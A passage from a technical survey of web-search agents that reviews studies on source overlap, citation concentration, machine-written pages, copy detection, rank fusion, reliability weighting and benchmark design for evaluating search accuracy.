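| AI Overviews and ordinary Google results | 0.18 |
| Gemini and ordinary Google results | 0.16 |
| AI Overviews and Gemini | 0.11 |
| Ordinary Google results, run twice | 0.78 |
| AI Overviews, run twice | 0.66 |
| Gemini, run twice | 0.46 |

Chance variation between runs therefore explains only part of the difference. But low overlap does not mean the AI products' sources were bad, because ordinary search engines also differ from each other. On a measure that gives more weight to top-ranked results, the similarity between Google's and Bing's ordinary results was only 0.14, lower than the similarity between Google's ordinary results and the sources of either AI product.

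The same overlap can also look large or small depending on how it is measured. *Does the Citation Matter?* reports that AI Overviews cited 44.4% of Google's top five health results. But the AI Overviews also listed many other pages, so the two sets shared 6,412 of 31,688 pages in total, a Jaccard similarity of 0.20, which is close to the 0.18 in the table.

*Characterizing Web Search in The Age of Generative AI* (2025) found that the overlap is higher when counting websites instead of individual pages. Tannenbaum reports an average overlap of only 0.008 for pages and 0.027 for websites across ChatGPT, Copilot, Google and Perplexity. That test used 15 questions, all about software for tracking a company's visibility in AI search, and Tannenbaum works in that industry.

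Small changes in wording can change the list of sources. When Grossman and colleagues made edits such as changing "what is" to "what's", the rank-weighted similarity of AI Overviews' sources was 0.49, compared with 0.69 for two runs of an identical query. A user who rephrases a question to check an answer may therefore see new links, but these could still repeat the same original claim.

### Measuring concentration

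The Gini index measures how unequally citations are spread across websites. It is 0 if every website receives the same number and approaches 1 if one of many websites receives nearly all of them. It equals the sum of the differences in citations between every pair of websites, divided by the number of websites times the total number of citations.

Suppose that an agent makes ten citations to four websites, seven to the first and one to each of the others. Three of the six pairs differ by 6 and the rest by 0, so the index is

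(6 + 6 + 6) / (4 × 10) = 0.45.

The index does not measure how many websites an agent uses. It would be 0 if the agent cited only two websites, five times each, or if it answered every question from a single page but used a different website each time. The index is therefore more informative alongside the number of sources per answer and the most-cited website's share, which *Auditing Source Exposure in Baidu and Google AI Search* (2026) also reports.

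*Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) compared six AI products with Google and Bing on 55,936 queries. The AI products showed an average of 4.3 pages from 3.4 domains per answer, while the traditional engines showed 10.3 pages from 7.3 domains. Yet every AI product had a lower Gini index than either traditional engine, meaning that it spread its citations more evenly across the web as a whole.

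Zhou and colleagues seem to have found the opposite. They used the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which squares each site's percentage share of visits and adds the results. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equally popular sites that would produce the same concentration. The index was 57 for ordinary search (equivalent to about 175 sites), 166 for Grok (about 60 sites) and 475 for Perplexity (about 21 sites).

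Both findings can be true because Zhang and colleagues counted links to all kinds of websites, while Zhou and colleagues counted visits to news and media sites. If an AI product cites a famous newspaper and a little-known blog equally often, but its users mostly click on the newspaper, the visits it generates will be more concentrated than its citations.

### Machine-written pages

In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) asked four AI products 712 questions about politics, health and the environment. The 25 most-cited domains received 23.8% of all citations, while 59.1% of domains received only one. They also ran the text of 19,154 cited pages through Pangram, a program that detects machine-written text, which flagged about 16% of the pages.

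| Product | Gini index | Cited pages per answer | Machine-written share of cited pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0.65 | 14.7 | 7.3% |
| Gemini | 0.60 | 7.3 | 14.7% |
| Perplexity | 0.56 | 7.9 | 9.4% |
| Copilot | 0.49 | 8.4 | 27.8% |

The true shares may be higher. Pangram made no errors on 200 human-written texts, but it missed 31.4% of 105 articles from websites that journalists had identified as machine-written. If it missed the same proportion of the machine-written pages among those cited, the overall share would be about 23%. Machine-written pages are not necessarily wrong, and Allaham and Diakopoulos did not check whether the cited pages were accurate.

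Since 2023, ranking researchers have also used "source bias" more narrowly, to mean a tendency to rank machine-written text above comparable text by people. Grossman and colleagues cite several studies in which AI-based retrieval systems favoured machine-written text. Those studies used small, fixed sets of documents, so they do not show how much the tendency affects live web search. The 16% figure does not show this either, because it would be evidence of a preference only if machine-written pages made up less than 16% of the relevant pages that the products could have cited.

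### Whether concentration is a fault

An agent that relies heavily on a few websites may simply have found the best ones. Zhou and colleagues offer some support for this. AI platforms sent people to sites with better average ratings for factual reporting than ordinary search did, even though the visits were more concentrated. Of the five platforms, Perplexity had the most concentrated visits and the best ratings, while Grok had the least concentrated visits and the worst ratings. In the table above, Copilot spread its citations most evenly and cited the largest share of machine-written pages.

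*WILDSEEK* (Ceron, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results from tests of three models with web search on real questions from chatbot users. The researchers counted the domains each model retrieved, rated the credibility of the informational domains where ratings existed, and checked the factual claims in the answers. The table covers questions with short, verifiable answers.

| Model | Different domains retrieved | Sources rated highly credible | Factual accuracy score (0 to 1) |
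|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 802 | 77.0% | 0.896 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5,844 | 67.1% | 0.852 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 4,950 | 63.2% | 0.916 |

Using credible websites did not guarantee the most accurate answers. Gemini had the highest accuracy score despite having the smallest share of credible sources, while GPT-5.4 used by far the fewest domains and had the largest share of credible ones.

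Zhang and colleagues take the opposite view, that a wider range of sources improves credibility. One of their main examples is Gemini, which had the lowest credibility scores and took 41% of its rated citations from Wikipedia. This result depends heavily on Media Bias/Fact Check rating Wikipedia slightly below the midpoint of the scale. If the rating had been higher, Gemini's reliance on Wikipedia would have looked like a strength.

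All these studies rate whole websites, not the pages or claims that an agent used. PayPal's website would score well on any such scale, but the agent described earlier still took an outdated claim from it. A better test would ask an agent the same questions twice, once normally and once with the websites it uses most removed from the results, and compare the accuracy of the answers. A drop in accuracy would show that relying on those websites was useful, but if accuracy stayed the same, the agent could use a wider range of sources without losing accuracy.

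The test should also include questions on which the websites the agent favours are known to be wrong, to measure the harm from relying on them. The researchers would need to record the pages that the agent retrieved but did not cite, because otherwise they could not tell whether it preferred one website or had no alternatives.

#### Answers centred on one country

An answer can rest on accurate sources and still be wrong for the user. Ceron and colleagues found that 9.1% of answers without search and 13.1% with it assumed US laws, institutions or norms when the question did not mention a country. Only Gemini improved significantly with search. The study tested only for improvements, so the overall increase could be due to chance.

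An answer about tenants' deposits, for example, could cite several excellent US government pages and be useless to someone in Canada. More US sources would not help. The agent would have to ask where the user lives or state which location it assumed.

### When one page decides the answer

Single-source dependence means an answer rests on one page, or on several pages that copy the same source. It is most likely on topics that few people write about. If a travel guide is the only page in the index that gives the Easton ferry fare, the agent will probably repeat any mistake in the guide, and no other search result will contradict it.

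An agent can also depend on one page when many others are available. Shah and Ozgur (2026), in *The Synthetic Web*, built four artificial webs, each with its own invented events and articles. They removed questions that a strong model could answer without searching, which left 587. Agents answered each question ten times with normal search results and ten times with one false but plausible article ranked first in their first search. The true articles were still available, and the agents could search practically without limit.

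| Who answered | Normal results | False article first |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 65.1% | 18.2% |
| o3 | 48.4% | 16.7% |
| o1 | 39.0% | 8.4% |
| GPT-4o | 27.2% | 3.8% |
| People (on a sample of questions) | 98% | 93% |

The agents hardly reacted to the conflicting evidence. GPT-5 searched or opened articles an average of 6.45 times per question with normal results and 6.61 times with the false article. The agents also remained highly confident in their wrong answers.

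The experiment probably exaggerates the danger for ordinary questions. The researchers wrote each false article to fit the question, with invented statistics and study names, and the models had no prior information about the artificial worlds to check the articles against. The models are also old. In the test by Hu and colleagues with false and misdated pages, a newer model lost less accuracy than GPT-5 did in this experiment. The experiment is closer to real searches about recent events or obscure subjects, where a model also has little prior information.

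In December 2025, hours before a boxing match between Jake Paul and Anthony Joshua, Grossman and colleagues searched Google for who had won. The AI Overview named Paul as the winner and cited several sources, but only one of them, a Facebook post by a satirical sports account, said that he had won. The number of citations made the answer look better supported than it was.

Topics with few pages are also the easiest to manipulate, because a company that wants a recommendation, or someone spreading a false claim, faces little competition. Allaham and Diakopoulos mention brands that publish machine-written lists of the best products in a category and rank themselves first. If other websites copy such a list, a search may return what looks like a consensus.

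### Tracing claims to their origin

The best protection is to count independent origins instead of pages. This can take some work, because AI products often cite copies. Columbia Journalism Review's *We compared eight AI search engines. They're all bad at citing news* found in 2025 that the products cited syndicated and copied versions of articles and sometimes invented links. An agent or a careful reader can check an important claim as follows:

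1. Open each cited page and confirm that it makes the claim, since some citations do not support the text they are attached to.
2. Look for signs of copying, such as a wire-service credit, identical sentences or the same unusual mistake.
3. Follow links and attributions back to the first publisher. If a page gives no source for the claim, search for its exact figures or wording.
4. Ask how the first publisher knew. A ferry operator sets its own fares, while a travel writer has to get them from somewhere.
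5. Check whether the first publisher has since corrected or withdrawn the claim, because copies often remain unchanged.
6. Count the origins that are left, treating all copies of one report as a single source.

Agreement between independent origins matters most for facts that nobody decides, such as the cause of an accident or the effect of a drug. When one organisation decides a fact, a single origin can be enough. The three travel guides and the newspaper report on the Easton ferry all got their figures from the operator, so the operator's latest announcement settles the fare, even though three pages contradict it.

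## Combining several search engines and sources

An agent with one search API can compare only the sources that API returns. Adding engines or databases gives it more sources to compare but also brings in more duplicates and errors, so the benefit depends on how the agent combines the results.

### Three designs

The simplest design is a fallback, in which the agent uses another engine only when its usual one fails. *InfoAgent* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a search agent that sends most queries to Google and turns to Brave and Bing if Google returns nothing. This adds few searches. For example, if Google fails on 5% of queries, the agent makes about 5% more searches.

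An agent that switches to a backup search engine only when the first returns an empty list will miss failures in which Google returns a substituted page. A developer could instead make the agent switch whenever the results don't cover the important words of the query. The backup also needs its own index, because two services that both scrape Google may return altered pages at the same time.

Another design is to query several engines at once and merge the results, which widens coverage. On ten questions, Tannenbaum found that four AI search products together listed an average of 43.4 different pages per question, while the broadest single list had 18.8. ChatGPT covered 42.6% of the combined pages and Copilot 11.4%. These figures do not measure the accuracy or relevance of the extra pages.

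An agent can also use specialised sources, such as a company register, a court's case records or a transport authority's fare database. A database returns a record instead of a ranked list of pages, and the record may include the dates when it applies. With such a record, an agent could confirm the Easton ferry fare without comparing travel guides. But the agent has to know that the database exists and which questions it covers.

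A narrow source is a poor replacement for web search. Zhang and colleagues trained one version of InfoAgent with a search tool limited to Wikipedia. That version answered 1.0% of BrowseComp questions correctly with the Wikipedia tool and 6.7% with their web search tool. Part of the difference may come from the web tool's better extracts, which a language model wrote to fit each query.

### Merging ranked lists

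Engines score pages on different scales, so an agent cannot merge their lists by comparing scores. Reciprocal rank fusion, which Cormack, Clarke and Büttcher (2009) introduced in *Reciprocal Rank Fusion outperforms Condorcet and individual Rank Learning Methods*, uses only each page's position. Every list that contains the page adds

1 / (60 + rank)

to its total, and the totals determine the merged order.

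Suppose that one engine ranks the ferry operator's fares page first and another omits it. A travel guide with the old fare comes fourth on one list and fifth on the other. The totals are

Operator: 1/61 ≈ 0.0164

Travel guide: 1/64 + 1/65 ≈ 0.0310,

so the guide wins.

With two lists of ten results, a page on both lists always scores at least 2/70, or 0.0286, which is more than any page on only one list can score. The constant 60 makes a first place worth only 15% more than a tenth place. With a constant of 2 or less, the operator's page would have beaten the guide.

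Cormack and colleagues included the constant to limit the influence of a single unusual system that ranks a page highly. They chose 60 in a pilot test that merged the results of 30 configurations of one search engine. They measured mean average precision, a score from 0 to 1 that is higher when relevant documents appear earlier. The score was 0.2145 with a constant of 60, and between 0.2123 and 0.2147 for the values they tried from 10 to 100. The best single configuration scored 0.2016.

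Across the pilot tests and four sets of entries to search competitions, fusion beat the best single system by an average of 4% to 5%. It lost in only one set, where a person had helped to produce the best entry. These gains may not carry over to a search agent, which typically merges two or three short lists. With so few lists, the formula does little more than count how many engines returned each page.

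Fusion therefore gives more weight to results the engines agree on, even when those results are wrong. The engines may each hold an old copy of a page or favour the same popular website, and false stories can spread from one source to another. *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents*, by Berti-Equille, Das Sarma and colleagues, gives two examples of such stories, a premature obituary of Steve Jobs and reports of a second United Airlines bankruptcy.

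The agent also has to recognise duplicates. It must follow Google's forwarding links to tell whether two engines returned the same page, and it should group copies published at different addresses. *IteraSim RAG* (2026), a system for fluid-simulation engineers, fuses the results of four versions of each query and treats passages with the same first 120 characters as duplicates. The system in *Scaling Retrieval Augmented Generation with RAG Fusion* (2026) counts a passage only once per list, at its best position, so that repetition within one list is not counted as agreement between lists.

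### When agreement is evidence

Suppose that three sources are each right 80% of the time, and the agent accepts any answer that at least two of them give. If the sources are independent, the chance that the majority is right is

0.8³ + (3 × 0.8² × 0.2) = 0.896.

If all three copy one origin, they are right or wrong together, and the figure stays at 80%. If they copy in half of cases and are independent in the rest, it is

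(0.5 × 0.896) + (0.5 × 0.8) = 0.848.

A majority vote can also lower accuracy. If each of three independent sources is right 40% of the time and there is one plausible wrong answer, the majority is right 35.2% of the time. Sources could easily be this unreliable just after a fare rise, when most pages still show the old fare.

Voting across sources works better when their mistakes differ. If ten pages each give a different wrong date for a battle and three give the right one, the right date still gets the most votes. Outdated pages are a bigger problem because they tend to share the same wrong answer.

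### Detecting copies from shared mistakes

Two independent sources often give the same correct answer but seldom make the same unusual mistake. Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava (2009), in *Integrating Conflicting Data*, used this to detect copying. In their model, a source is wrong with probability *ε*, in which case it gives one of *n* equally likely wrong values. A copier takes each value from another source with probability *c*. The table gives the probability that two sources share a value.

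| Shared value | Independent sources | One copies the other |
|---|---|---|
| True | (1 − *ε*)² | *c*(1 − *ε*) + (1 − *c*)(1 − *ε*)² |
| False | *ε*²/*n* | *cε* + (1 − *c*)*ε*²/*n* |

With an error rate of 20%, 100 possible wrong values and a copying probability of 80%, two sources are 1.2 times as likely to share a true value when one copies the other as when they are independent, and 400 times as likely to share a false one.

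A shared outdated fact is much weaker evidence of copying. Two travel writers could each have gotten the $80 ferry fare from the operator before it changed. If $80 is the only wrong answer anyone would give, so that *n* is 1, they are only about four times as likely to share it if there was copying. A shared misprint, such as $29, would be much stronger evidence.

The method gives likely copiers a smaller vote instead of ignoring them, because a copier may have checked some values independently. Suppose three sources agree and each pair has a 40% chance of being linked by copying. The first source counts as one vote, the second as 1 − (0.4 × 0.8) = 0.68, and the third as 0.68² ≈ 0.46. Together they count as about 2.1 votes instead of three.

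Identifying which sources copy and identifying which values are false each depend on the other's result, so the program estimates them in turn and repeats until the estimates stop changing.

Dong and colleagues tested this on 24,364 listings of computer science books from 877 online bookstores. The program had to identify each book's authors, and the researchers checked 100 of its answers against the books' covers.

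| Method | Books with the right authors |
|---|---|
| Plain voting | 71% |
| Voting weighted by each store's estimated accuracy | 79% |
| Voting with copies discounted | 83% |
| Both adjustments | 87% |
| Both, with credit for similar author lists | 89% |

Popularity was a poor guide to accuracy. Ten bookstores each appeared to have been copied by more than ten others, but a vote among just those ten bookstores gave the right authors for only 58% of the books.

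A search agent cannot easily apply this method to a single question, because the method compares the same sources on many facts, but a developer could use stored results from past questions for that comparison. Deliberate deception is also harder to detect than ordinary copying. In one simulation with 25 other sources, 1,000 sources that copied everything from one false source could not overturn a single true value. Six were enough when they copied half of their values and chose the rest at random.

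### Weighting sources by reliability

A source that is usually right should count for more than one that is often wrong. Dong and colleagues give a source with accuracy *A* a weight of

ln[*nA* / (1 − *A*)].

If there is only one plausible wrong answer, a source that is right 90% of the time has a weight of 2.20, and one that is right 60% of the time has a weight of 0.41. It takes six of the weaker sources to outweigh the stronger one.

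A system can estimate each source's accuracy by comparing its answers with those of the other sources. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability* (Hwang, Park and colleagues, 2024) proposes a method for this called RA-RAG. It prepares a set of factual questions, then answers each question separately from each source's documents. It takes a vote on each question, with all sources weighted equally at first. It then gives more weight to the sources that agreed with the winning answers and votes again, repeating both steps until the weights stop changing.

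In one example, the question was when the eighth season of the television series *Shameless* would return. Two sources gave November 2018 and a third gave November 2017, which was correct. The method selected the third source's answer because it had estimated that source's reliability at 0.89, compared with 0.26 and 0.32 for the other two.

To save time, RA-RAG consults sources in descending order of reliability and stops once four have provided relevant information. The table shows its accuracy and cost with GPT-4o-mini on questions from Google users. The sources were artificial, with an average reliability of 60%, and each had a 60% chance of covering a given question.

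| Sources available | Sources used | Model calls per question | Tokens per question | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | All | 5 | 3,138 | 59.7% |
| 5 | Up to four relevant | 4.87 | 3,055 | 59.7% |
| 10 | All | 10 | 6,272 | 74.4% |
| 10 | Up to four relevant | 6.79 | 4,251 | 72.7% |
| 1,000 | All | 1,000 | 627,115 | 78.0% |
| 1,000 | Up to four relevant | 8.66 | 5,415 | 76.8% |

Most of the benefit came from having more sources to choose from, not from reading them all. When the program used the four most reliable of 1,000 sources without checking whether they covered the question, accuracy fell from 76.8% to 68.9%. An agent should therefore not consult an official database just because it is trustworthy.

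Hwang and colleagues also used Google News to estimate the reliability of two politicians and an account on X. The estimates were 0.175, 0.539 and 0.660, fairly close to the 0.165, 0.606 and 0.738 they calculated from fact-checkers' verdicts. The researchers warn that the method works less well for specialised subjects, because there are fewer other sources to compare. A reliable source can also suddenly become unreliable, for example if someone hacks its account.

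Later designs use source reliability in different ways. After every answer, *A Decentralized Retrieval Augmented Generation System with Source Reliabilities Secured on Blockchain* (2025) updates the scores of the sources it used, so it could respond sooner to such a change. *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) multiplies a document's similarity to the query by a score for its source. A document with a similarity of 0.80 from a source rated 0.9 therefore scores 0.72 and ranks above one with a similarity of 0.90 from a source rated 0.7, which scores 0.63.

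Reliability estimates based on agreement can overrate sources that copy the same errors, because those sources agree with one another. In simulations with many copiers, Dong and colleagues found that weighting by accuracy without allowing for copying gave worse results than plain voting. RA-RAG does not check for copying, so a developer who uses it on web pages should group the copies first.

### Giving each document its own model

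Voting selects a single answer, but an ambiguous question may have several correct ones. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (Wang, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) introduces RAMDocs, a test that combines ambiguity with false and irrelevant documents. Its 500 questions average 2.20 valid answers and 5.53 documents each. On average, 3.84 of the documents support a valid answer, and the rest are irrelevant or contain a false answer that the researchers inserted. A response counts as correct only if it includes every valid answer and no false one.

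Their method, MADAM-RAG, works as follows:

1. A separate copy of the model reads each document and answers from that document alone.
2. Another copy, the aggregator, compares the answers and writes a summary with reasons.
3. Each document's model reads the summary and either keeps or changes its answer.
4. The process ends when no model changes its answer, or after three rounds.

If a user asks when Michael Jordan was born, one document might give 1963 for the basketball player and another 1956 for the professor of the same name. The aggregator should keep both answers. If a third document says the basketball player was born in 1998, the model assigned to that document should fail to defend the claim.

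The table compares the debate method with putting all the documents in a single prompt. FaithEval tests resistance to false information. AmbigDocs tests questions about shared names, where a correct response must include every valid answer. Each cell shows the percentage of correct responses with the single prompt, then with the debate.

| Model | FaithEval | AmbigDocs | RAMDocs |
|---|---|---|---|
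| Llama-3.3-70B | 27.3 → 43.1 | 54.2 → 58.2 | 32.6 → 34.4 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 38.5 → 57.7 | 41.2 → 52.7 | 20.6 → 26.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 21.0 → 38.5 | 51.5 → 63.0 | 25.0 → 28.0 |

Debate helped in every case, but the gains were small when all the problems occurred together. The models are also old, and newer ones may handle a single prompt better. With five or six documents and three rounds, the method can require about 20 model calls instead of one.

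Debate reduces the advantage of answers that many documents repeat. When one valid answer had three supporting documents and another had only one, the single-prompt method tended to drop the second answer, and MADAM-RAG lost less accuracy than it did. When Wang and colleagues added up to three false documents to questions with two correct ones, the single-prompt method's performance fell by 46%. MADAM-RAG's performance also declined, though it remained the best method.

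An agent can also compare sources on individual claims instead of whole documents. *Cross-platform epistemic verification for improving factual reliability in AI-generated news summarization* (2026) splits a news summary into claims and estimates the reliability of each claim from the agreements and contradictions among several sources.

### What extra engines cost

Querying two engines at the same time takes as long as the slower one, while querying them in turn takes as long as both together. Either way, there are two searches to pay for, and the cost adds up in long investigations. In one test on BrowseComp, InfoAgent made an average of 33.5 searches and page visits per question.

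Extra results also take up space in the model's limited context window. InfoAgent gives its model only five results per search because more results wasted tokens without improving its answers. An agent that merges several lists should therefore shorten the merged list before passing it to the model.

Adding search engines can bring in more results that contradict the correct answer than results that support it. In the comparison by Selvam and Ghosh, pooling Brave's unopened results with those from Tavily and Firecrawl would add 128 contradicting results and 58 supporting ones. These totals include repeated results, some of which a merging program would remove.

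A developer may get more from improving one search system than from adding another. *T-Search* (2026) describes an open search agent whose final ten results included an average of 56.0% of the relevant documents. Using a language model to reorder the search results raised this to 62.9%. Merging several runs of the agent also found more relevant documents without a second engine, but it required more computation.

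### Why a union of engines overstates the gain

Selvam and Ghosh counted a question as solved if any of the three services led to the right answer, which gave a total of 44, against 26 for the best service alone. This method assumes that someone already knows which answer is right, whereas a real agent would have to choose without knowing. The researchers say that the figure does not show that a workable system could achieve the gain.

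Choosing among the answers would be hard because often only one service led to the right one. All three services led to the right answer on 10 questions, exactly two on 12, and exactly one on 22. A majority vote would be certain to get only the first two groups right, or 22 questions, fewer than any service got right alone. In the last group, the agent would have one right answer and two wrong ones. If all three answers always differed and the agent chose at random, it would get about seven questions in this group right, for a total of 29.

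Some of the 18-question gain may also be due to chance, because an agent can give different answers to the same question even with the same service. To measure this, a developer could run the agent three times with one service and calculate the union of those runs too.

Choosing the best search service in advance would avoid having to compare answers, but it is also difficult. *Latency-Quality Routing for Functionally Equivalent Tools in LLM Agents* (2026) compared Tavily, Brave and DuckDuckGo on 200 questions. Many questions ended in a tie. Tavily won most often, but Brave and DuckDuckGo each did best on a substantial number, with no clear pattern by question type.

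More retrieval may not help if the agent has already retrieved the answer but does not use it. With each of the three services, Selvam and Ghosh's agent gave between 53 and 57 wrong answers even though the retrieved text contained the words of the correct answer. Those words were not always usable evidence, but finding more pages would probably not have corrected many of these errors.

### When to stop

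An agent needs a rule for deciding when another source is no longer worth the cost. Suppose again that each source is right 80% of the time and that there is only one plausible wrong answer. If two independent sources agree, the chance that they are right is

0.8² / (0.8² + 0.2²) ≈ 0.94.

If one of two sources copies the other in half of cases, the chance that they are right when they agree is only about 86%. If two independent sources agree and a third independent source disagrees, the chance that the majority is right falls to 80%, the same as for a single source. Finding out why the third source disagrees is therefore better than accepting the majority.

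A practical rule for a factual question is:

1. If one organisation decides the fact, stop after finding its current statement for the relevant date and case.
2. Otherwise, stop when two independent origins agree and no credible source contradicts them.
3. If sources conflict, search for the reason, such as a recent change or a difference in scope. Do not add engines merely to obtain a majority.
4. If a differently worded search on another engine finds no new origin and no explanation for the conflict, stop and report the disagreement.
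5. Set a limit in advance, such as four relevant sources, and raise it when a wrong answer would be costly.

The limit of four sources comes from Hwang and colleagues, who found that accuracy levelled off at about four in tests with nine artificial sources. A developer should adjust the limit using real questions, since some of the four web pages may share an origin.

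## Testing a search agent and locating its failures

A search agent's accuracy score depends on what the model already knew, what the search service returned and how well the model used those results. A developer has to separate these three factors before deciding whether the agent needs better queries, another search engine or a different model.

### Four test runs

The developer needs a set of questions with known answers and, for each question, the pages that support the answer. The agent then answers the same questions in four ways:

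1. Closed book, with every search tool switched off.
2. Live search, with its normal tools, while the developer saves every query, result and opened page.
3. Frozen results, with saved pages in place of the live web.
4. Correct evidence only, with just the pages that support the answer.

The difference between the first two runs is the net benefit of search. The developer should count the answers that search corrected separately from those it made wrong, because a small net gain can hide many of both.

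Testing an agent on frozen search results keeps changes in the web and the search service from affecting its scores. If live scores drift from week to week while frozen scores stay the same, the cause lies outside the model. Frozen results also allow a fair comparison of two models. But if the agent writes a new query, there is no saved response to return. To avoid this problem, the developer can either put the saved pages in the prompt, which tests only how the model uses them, or build a fixed collection that the agent can search freely.

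In *BrowseComp-Plus*, Chen, Ma and colleagues took the second approach because commercial search APIs change and reveal little about how they work, which makes results hard to repeat. According to *Self-Evolving Search Index* (2026), the benchmark has 830 questions from BrowseComp and a fixed collection of 100,195 documents, with labels that identify the evidence for each answer. Developers can also use these labels to measure evidence recall, the share of the labelled documents that the agent retrieved at any point. High recall with low accuracy means the agent finds the evidence but misuses it.

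The gap between the third and fourth runs measures how much missing and misleading evidence hurts the agent's performance. Any errors that remain in the fourth run come from misreading or from a faulty answer key.

The table shows the percentage of correct answers in three of the runs. The first two rows come from Hu and colleagues, who used 144 questions about changing facts. The third comes from *SEALQA* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), which used the 254 questions of SealQA-Hard. The comparison of search APIs described earlier took its sample from the same set.

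| Model | No search | Live search | Correct evidence only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 35.4 | 58.3 | 70.8 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 16.7 | 40.3 | 70.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 15.0 | 20.5 | 48.0 |

GPT-5.4-mini and Qwen3.8-27B were almost equally accurate when given the correct evidence, but 18 points apart with live search. GPT-5.4-mini used OpenAI's search service and Qwen used Tavily's, but this explains little of the gap, because Qwen reached only 42.4% with OpenAI's results. Qwen's main weakness must be finding the evidence or picking it out from other pages. GPT-4.1 had a further problem, since it missed more than half of its questions even with no distracting pages.

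A second model usually grades the answers. The grader that Pham and colleagues used agreed with people on 98 of 100 answers.

### How many questions a test needs

If an agent answers a share *p* of *n* questions correctly, the 95% interval extends on either side by about

1.96 × √[*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*].

At 25% accuracy on 100 questions, this is

1.96 × √(0.25 × 0.75 / 100) ≈ 0.085,

or 8.5 percentage points. The agent's true accuracy on questions of this kind could plausibly be anywhere from 16.5% to 33.5%. Halving the interval takes four times as many questions.

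When two agents answer the same questions, the ones that both get right or both get wrong say nothing about which agent is better. If one agent alone is right on *b* questions and the other alone on *c*, the interval for the difference extends on either side by about

1.96 × √[*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*] / *n*.

Suppose one agent leads another by five points on 100 questions. If the first agent alone is right on eight questions and the second alone on three, the lead has a margin of error of 6.4 points. If those counts are 20 and 15, the lead is the same but the margin of error is 11.6 points. Both margins are larger than the lead, so neither result is clear evidence that the first agent is better.

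Running each question several times reduces the effect of random variation in the agent's behaviour, but only adding more questions reduces the effect of chance in which questions the test includes.

### Benchmarks with different controls

#### Speed of change

FreshQA, a 2023 benchmark, groups questions into never-changing, slow-changing (the answer changes over several years) and fast-changing (the answer typically changes within a year). An agent that does much worse on fast-changing questions probably has trouble with outdated information rather than with search in general.

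The questions stay fixed, so newer models can answer many of them from memory. Zhang, McKeown and Muresan (2025) tested this in *LIVENEWSBENCH* by switching off internet access. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on three benchmarks, including their own.

| Model, without search | FreshQA, all | FreshQA, fast-changing | SealQA-Hard | LiveNewsBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 72.2 | 47.4 | 31.9 | 21.5 |
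| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.3 | 46.8 | 46.5 | 20.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.8 | 42.9 | 23.2 | 13.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 with reasoning | 61.0 | 40.9 | 31.5 | 10.0 |

An agent that scores 75% on FreshQA may therefore have gained almost nothing from search.

#### Conflicting results

SealQA controls what the search is likely to return, and labels each question by whether the expected results mix right and wrong answers or contain no right answer. Six researchers spent eight months writing the questions. For the hardest set of 111, they kept only questions that several models failed in all 10 to 15 attempts, so the selection partly explains low scores on this set.

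Search made some models less accurate. DeepSeek-R1 answered 22.4% of the 254 questions correctly without search and 11.0% when the researchers put Google results in its prompt. A separate comparison in the paper gives 19.3% and 15.4%, so the size of the loss is uncertain. Accuracy fell from 32.9% to 15.2% on facts that never change and from 24.3% to 9.9% on slow-changing ones, but rose slightly, from 6.2% to 7.8%, on fast-changing ones. Misleading text in the search results apparently led the model to wrong answers on questions it could have answered correctly without search.

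DeepSeek-R1 could not choose its own queries in this test, but agents that do may also lose accuracy. Hu and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 answered 48.6% of their 144 questions correctly without search, 41.0% with Tavily, 36.1% with DuckDuckGo and 70.1% with OpenAI's own search. A developer who skipped the closed-book run would not have known that Tavily and DuckDuckGo lowered the model's accuracy.

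In 2025, GPT-5 with search scored 63.8% on the 254 questions, the highest of the models that Pham and colleagues tested. They tested it after publishing the questions, so the answers could have been in its training data or search results. The questions are also hard for people. Five researchers with 15 minutes per question averaged 38.8% on a sample of 50, and 50.4% when they received five pages, one of which contained the answer.

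#### Recent news

LiveNewsBench tests search on events that the models are unlikely to have seen in training. GPT-5.1 wrote each question from several articles about the same event, then answered it independently as a check. The test questions came from news in November and December 2025, and a person reviewed them until 200 had passed. The researchers plan to replace the questions every three months.

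With up to five searches and five page visits, DeepSeek V3.2 with reasoning raised its score from 10.0% to 84.5%, and GPT-5.2 raised its score from 21.5% to 74.0%. However, models can sometimes guess the answers to questions about recent events. When asked which US agency had struck a dock in Venezuela, several models correctly inferred without searching that it was the CIA, based on the agency's history of covert operations.

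The software around the model had a large effect. GPT-5.2 scored 90.0% with OpenAI's own search system, 16 points higher than with the researchers' program. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 82.0% with the researchers' program but 40.0% with Anthropic's system. The researchers could not explain these differences because the companies' systems had no fixed search limit and little of their inner workings was visible. Kimi K2 Thinking scored 48.0%, largely because it wrote its search or page requests in the wrong format on 44% of the questions. Developers can check the logs for such faults before blaming a model's search ability.

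#### Recent facts in long searches

*EvoBrowseComp* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combines recent facts with long chains of clues. Its 400 English and 400 Chinese questions all have answers based on information from 2026, and the evidence for each question comes from 4.2 websites on average. Agents based on DeepSeek-V3.2 found the facts, checked them against other sources, wrote the questions and looked for shortcuts that would make the questions too easy. People using a browser but no AI solved 22% of a sample within two hours.

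In June 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered 46.2% of the English questions with search and 9.0% without. On the Chinese questions, it scored 38.3% with search and 14.0% without. Faulty benchmark items may account for some of the remaining errors, because only 87.8% of a sample of 400 items passed every human check.

The test also shows how a limit on searching can distort a comparison. DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 34.5% on the English questions at high reasoning effort but 16.5% at maximum effort. At maximum effort, it exceeded the limit of 40 searches and page visits on 75.5% of the questions. With a higher limit, maximum effort might have produced the better score.

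### LiveBrowseComp

*LiveBrowseComp* (2026) examines whether search agents discover answers or mainly check what they already suspect. The researchers first tested this on BrowseComp, whose questions date from 2025, and then built a new benchmark based on recent facts.

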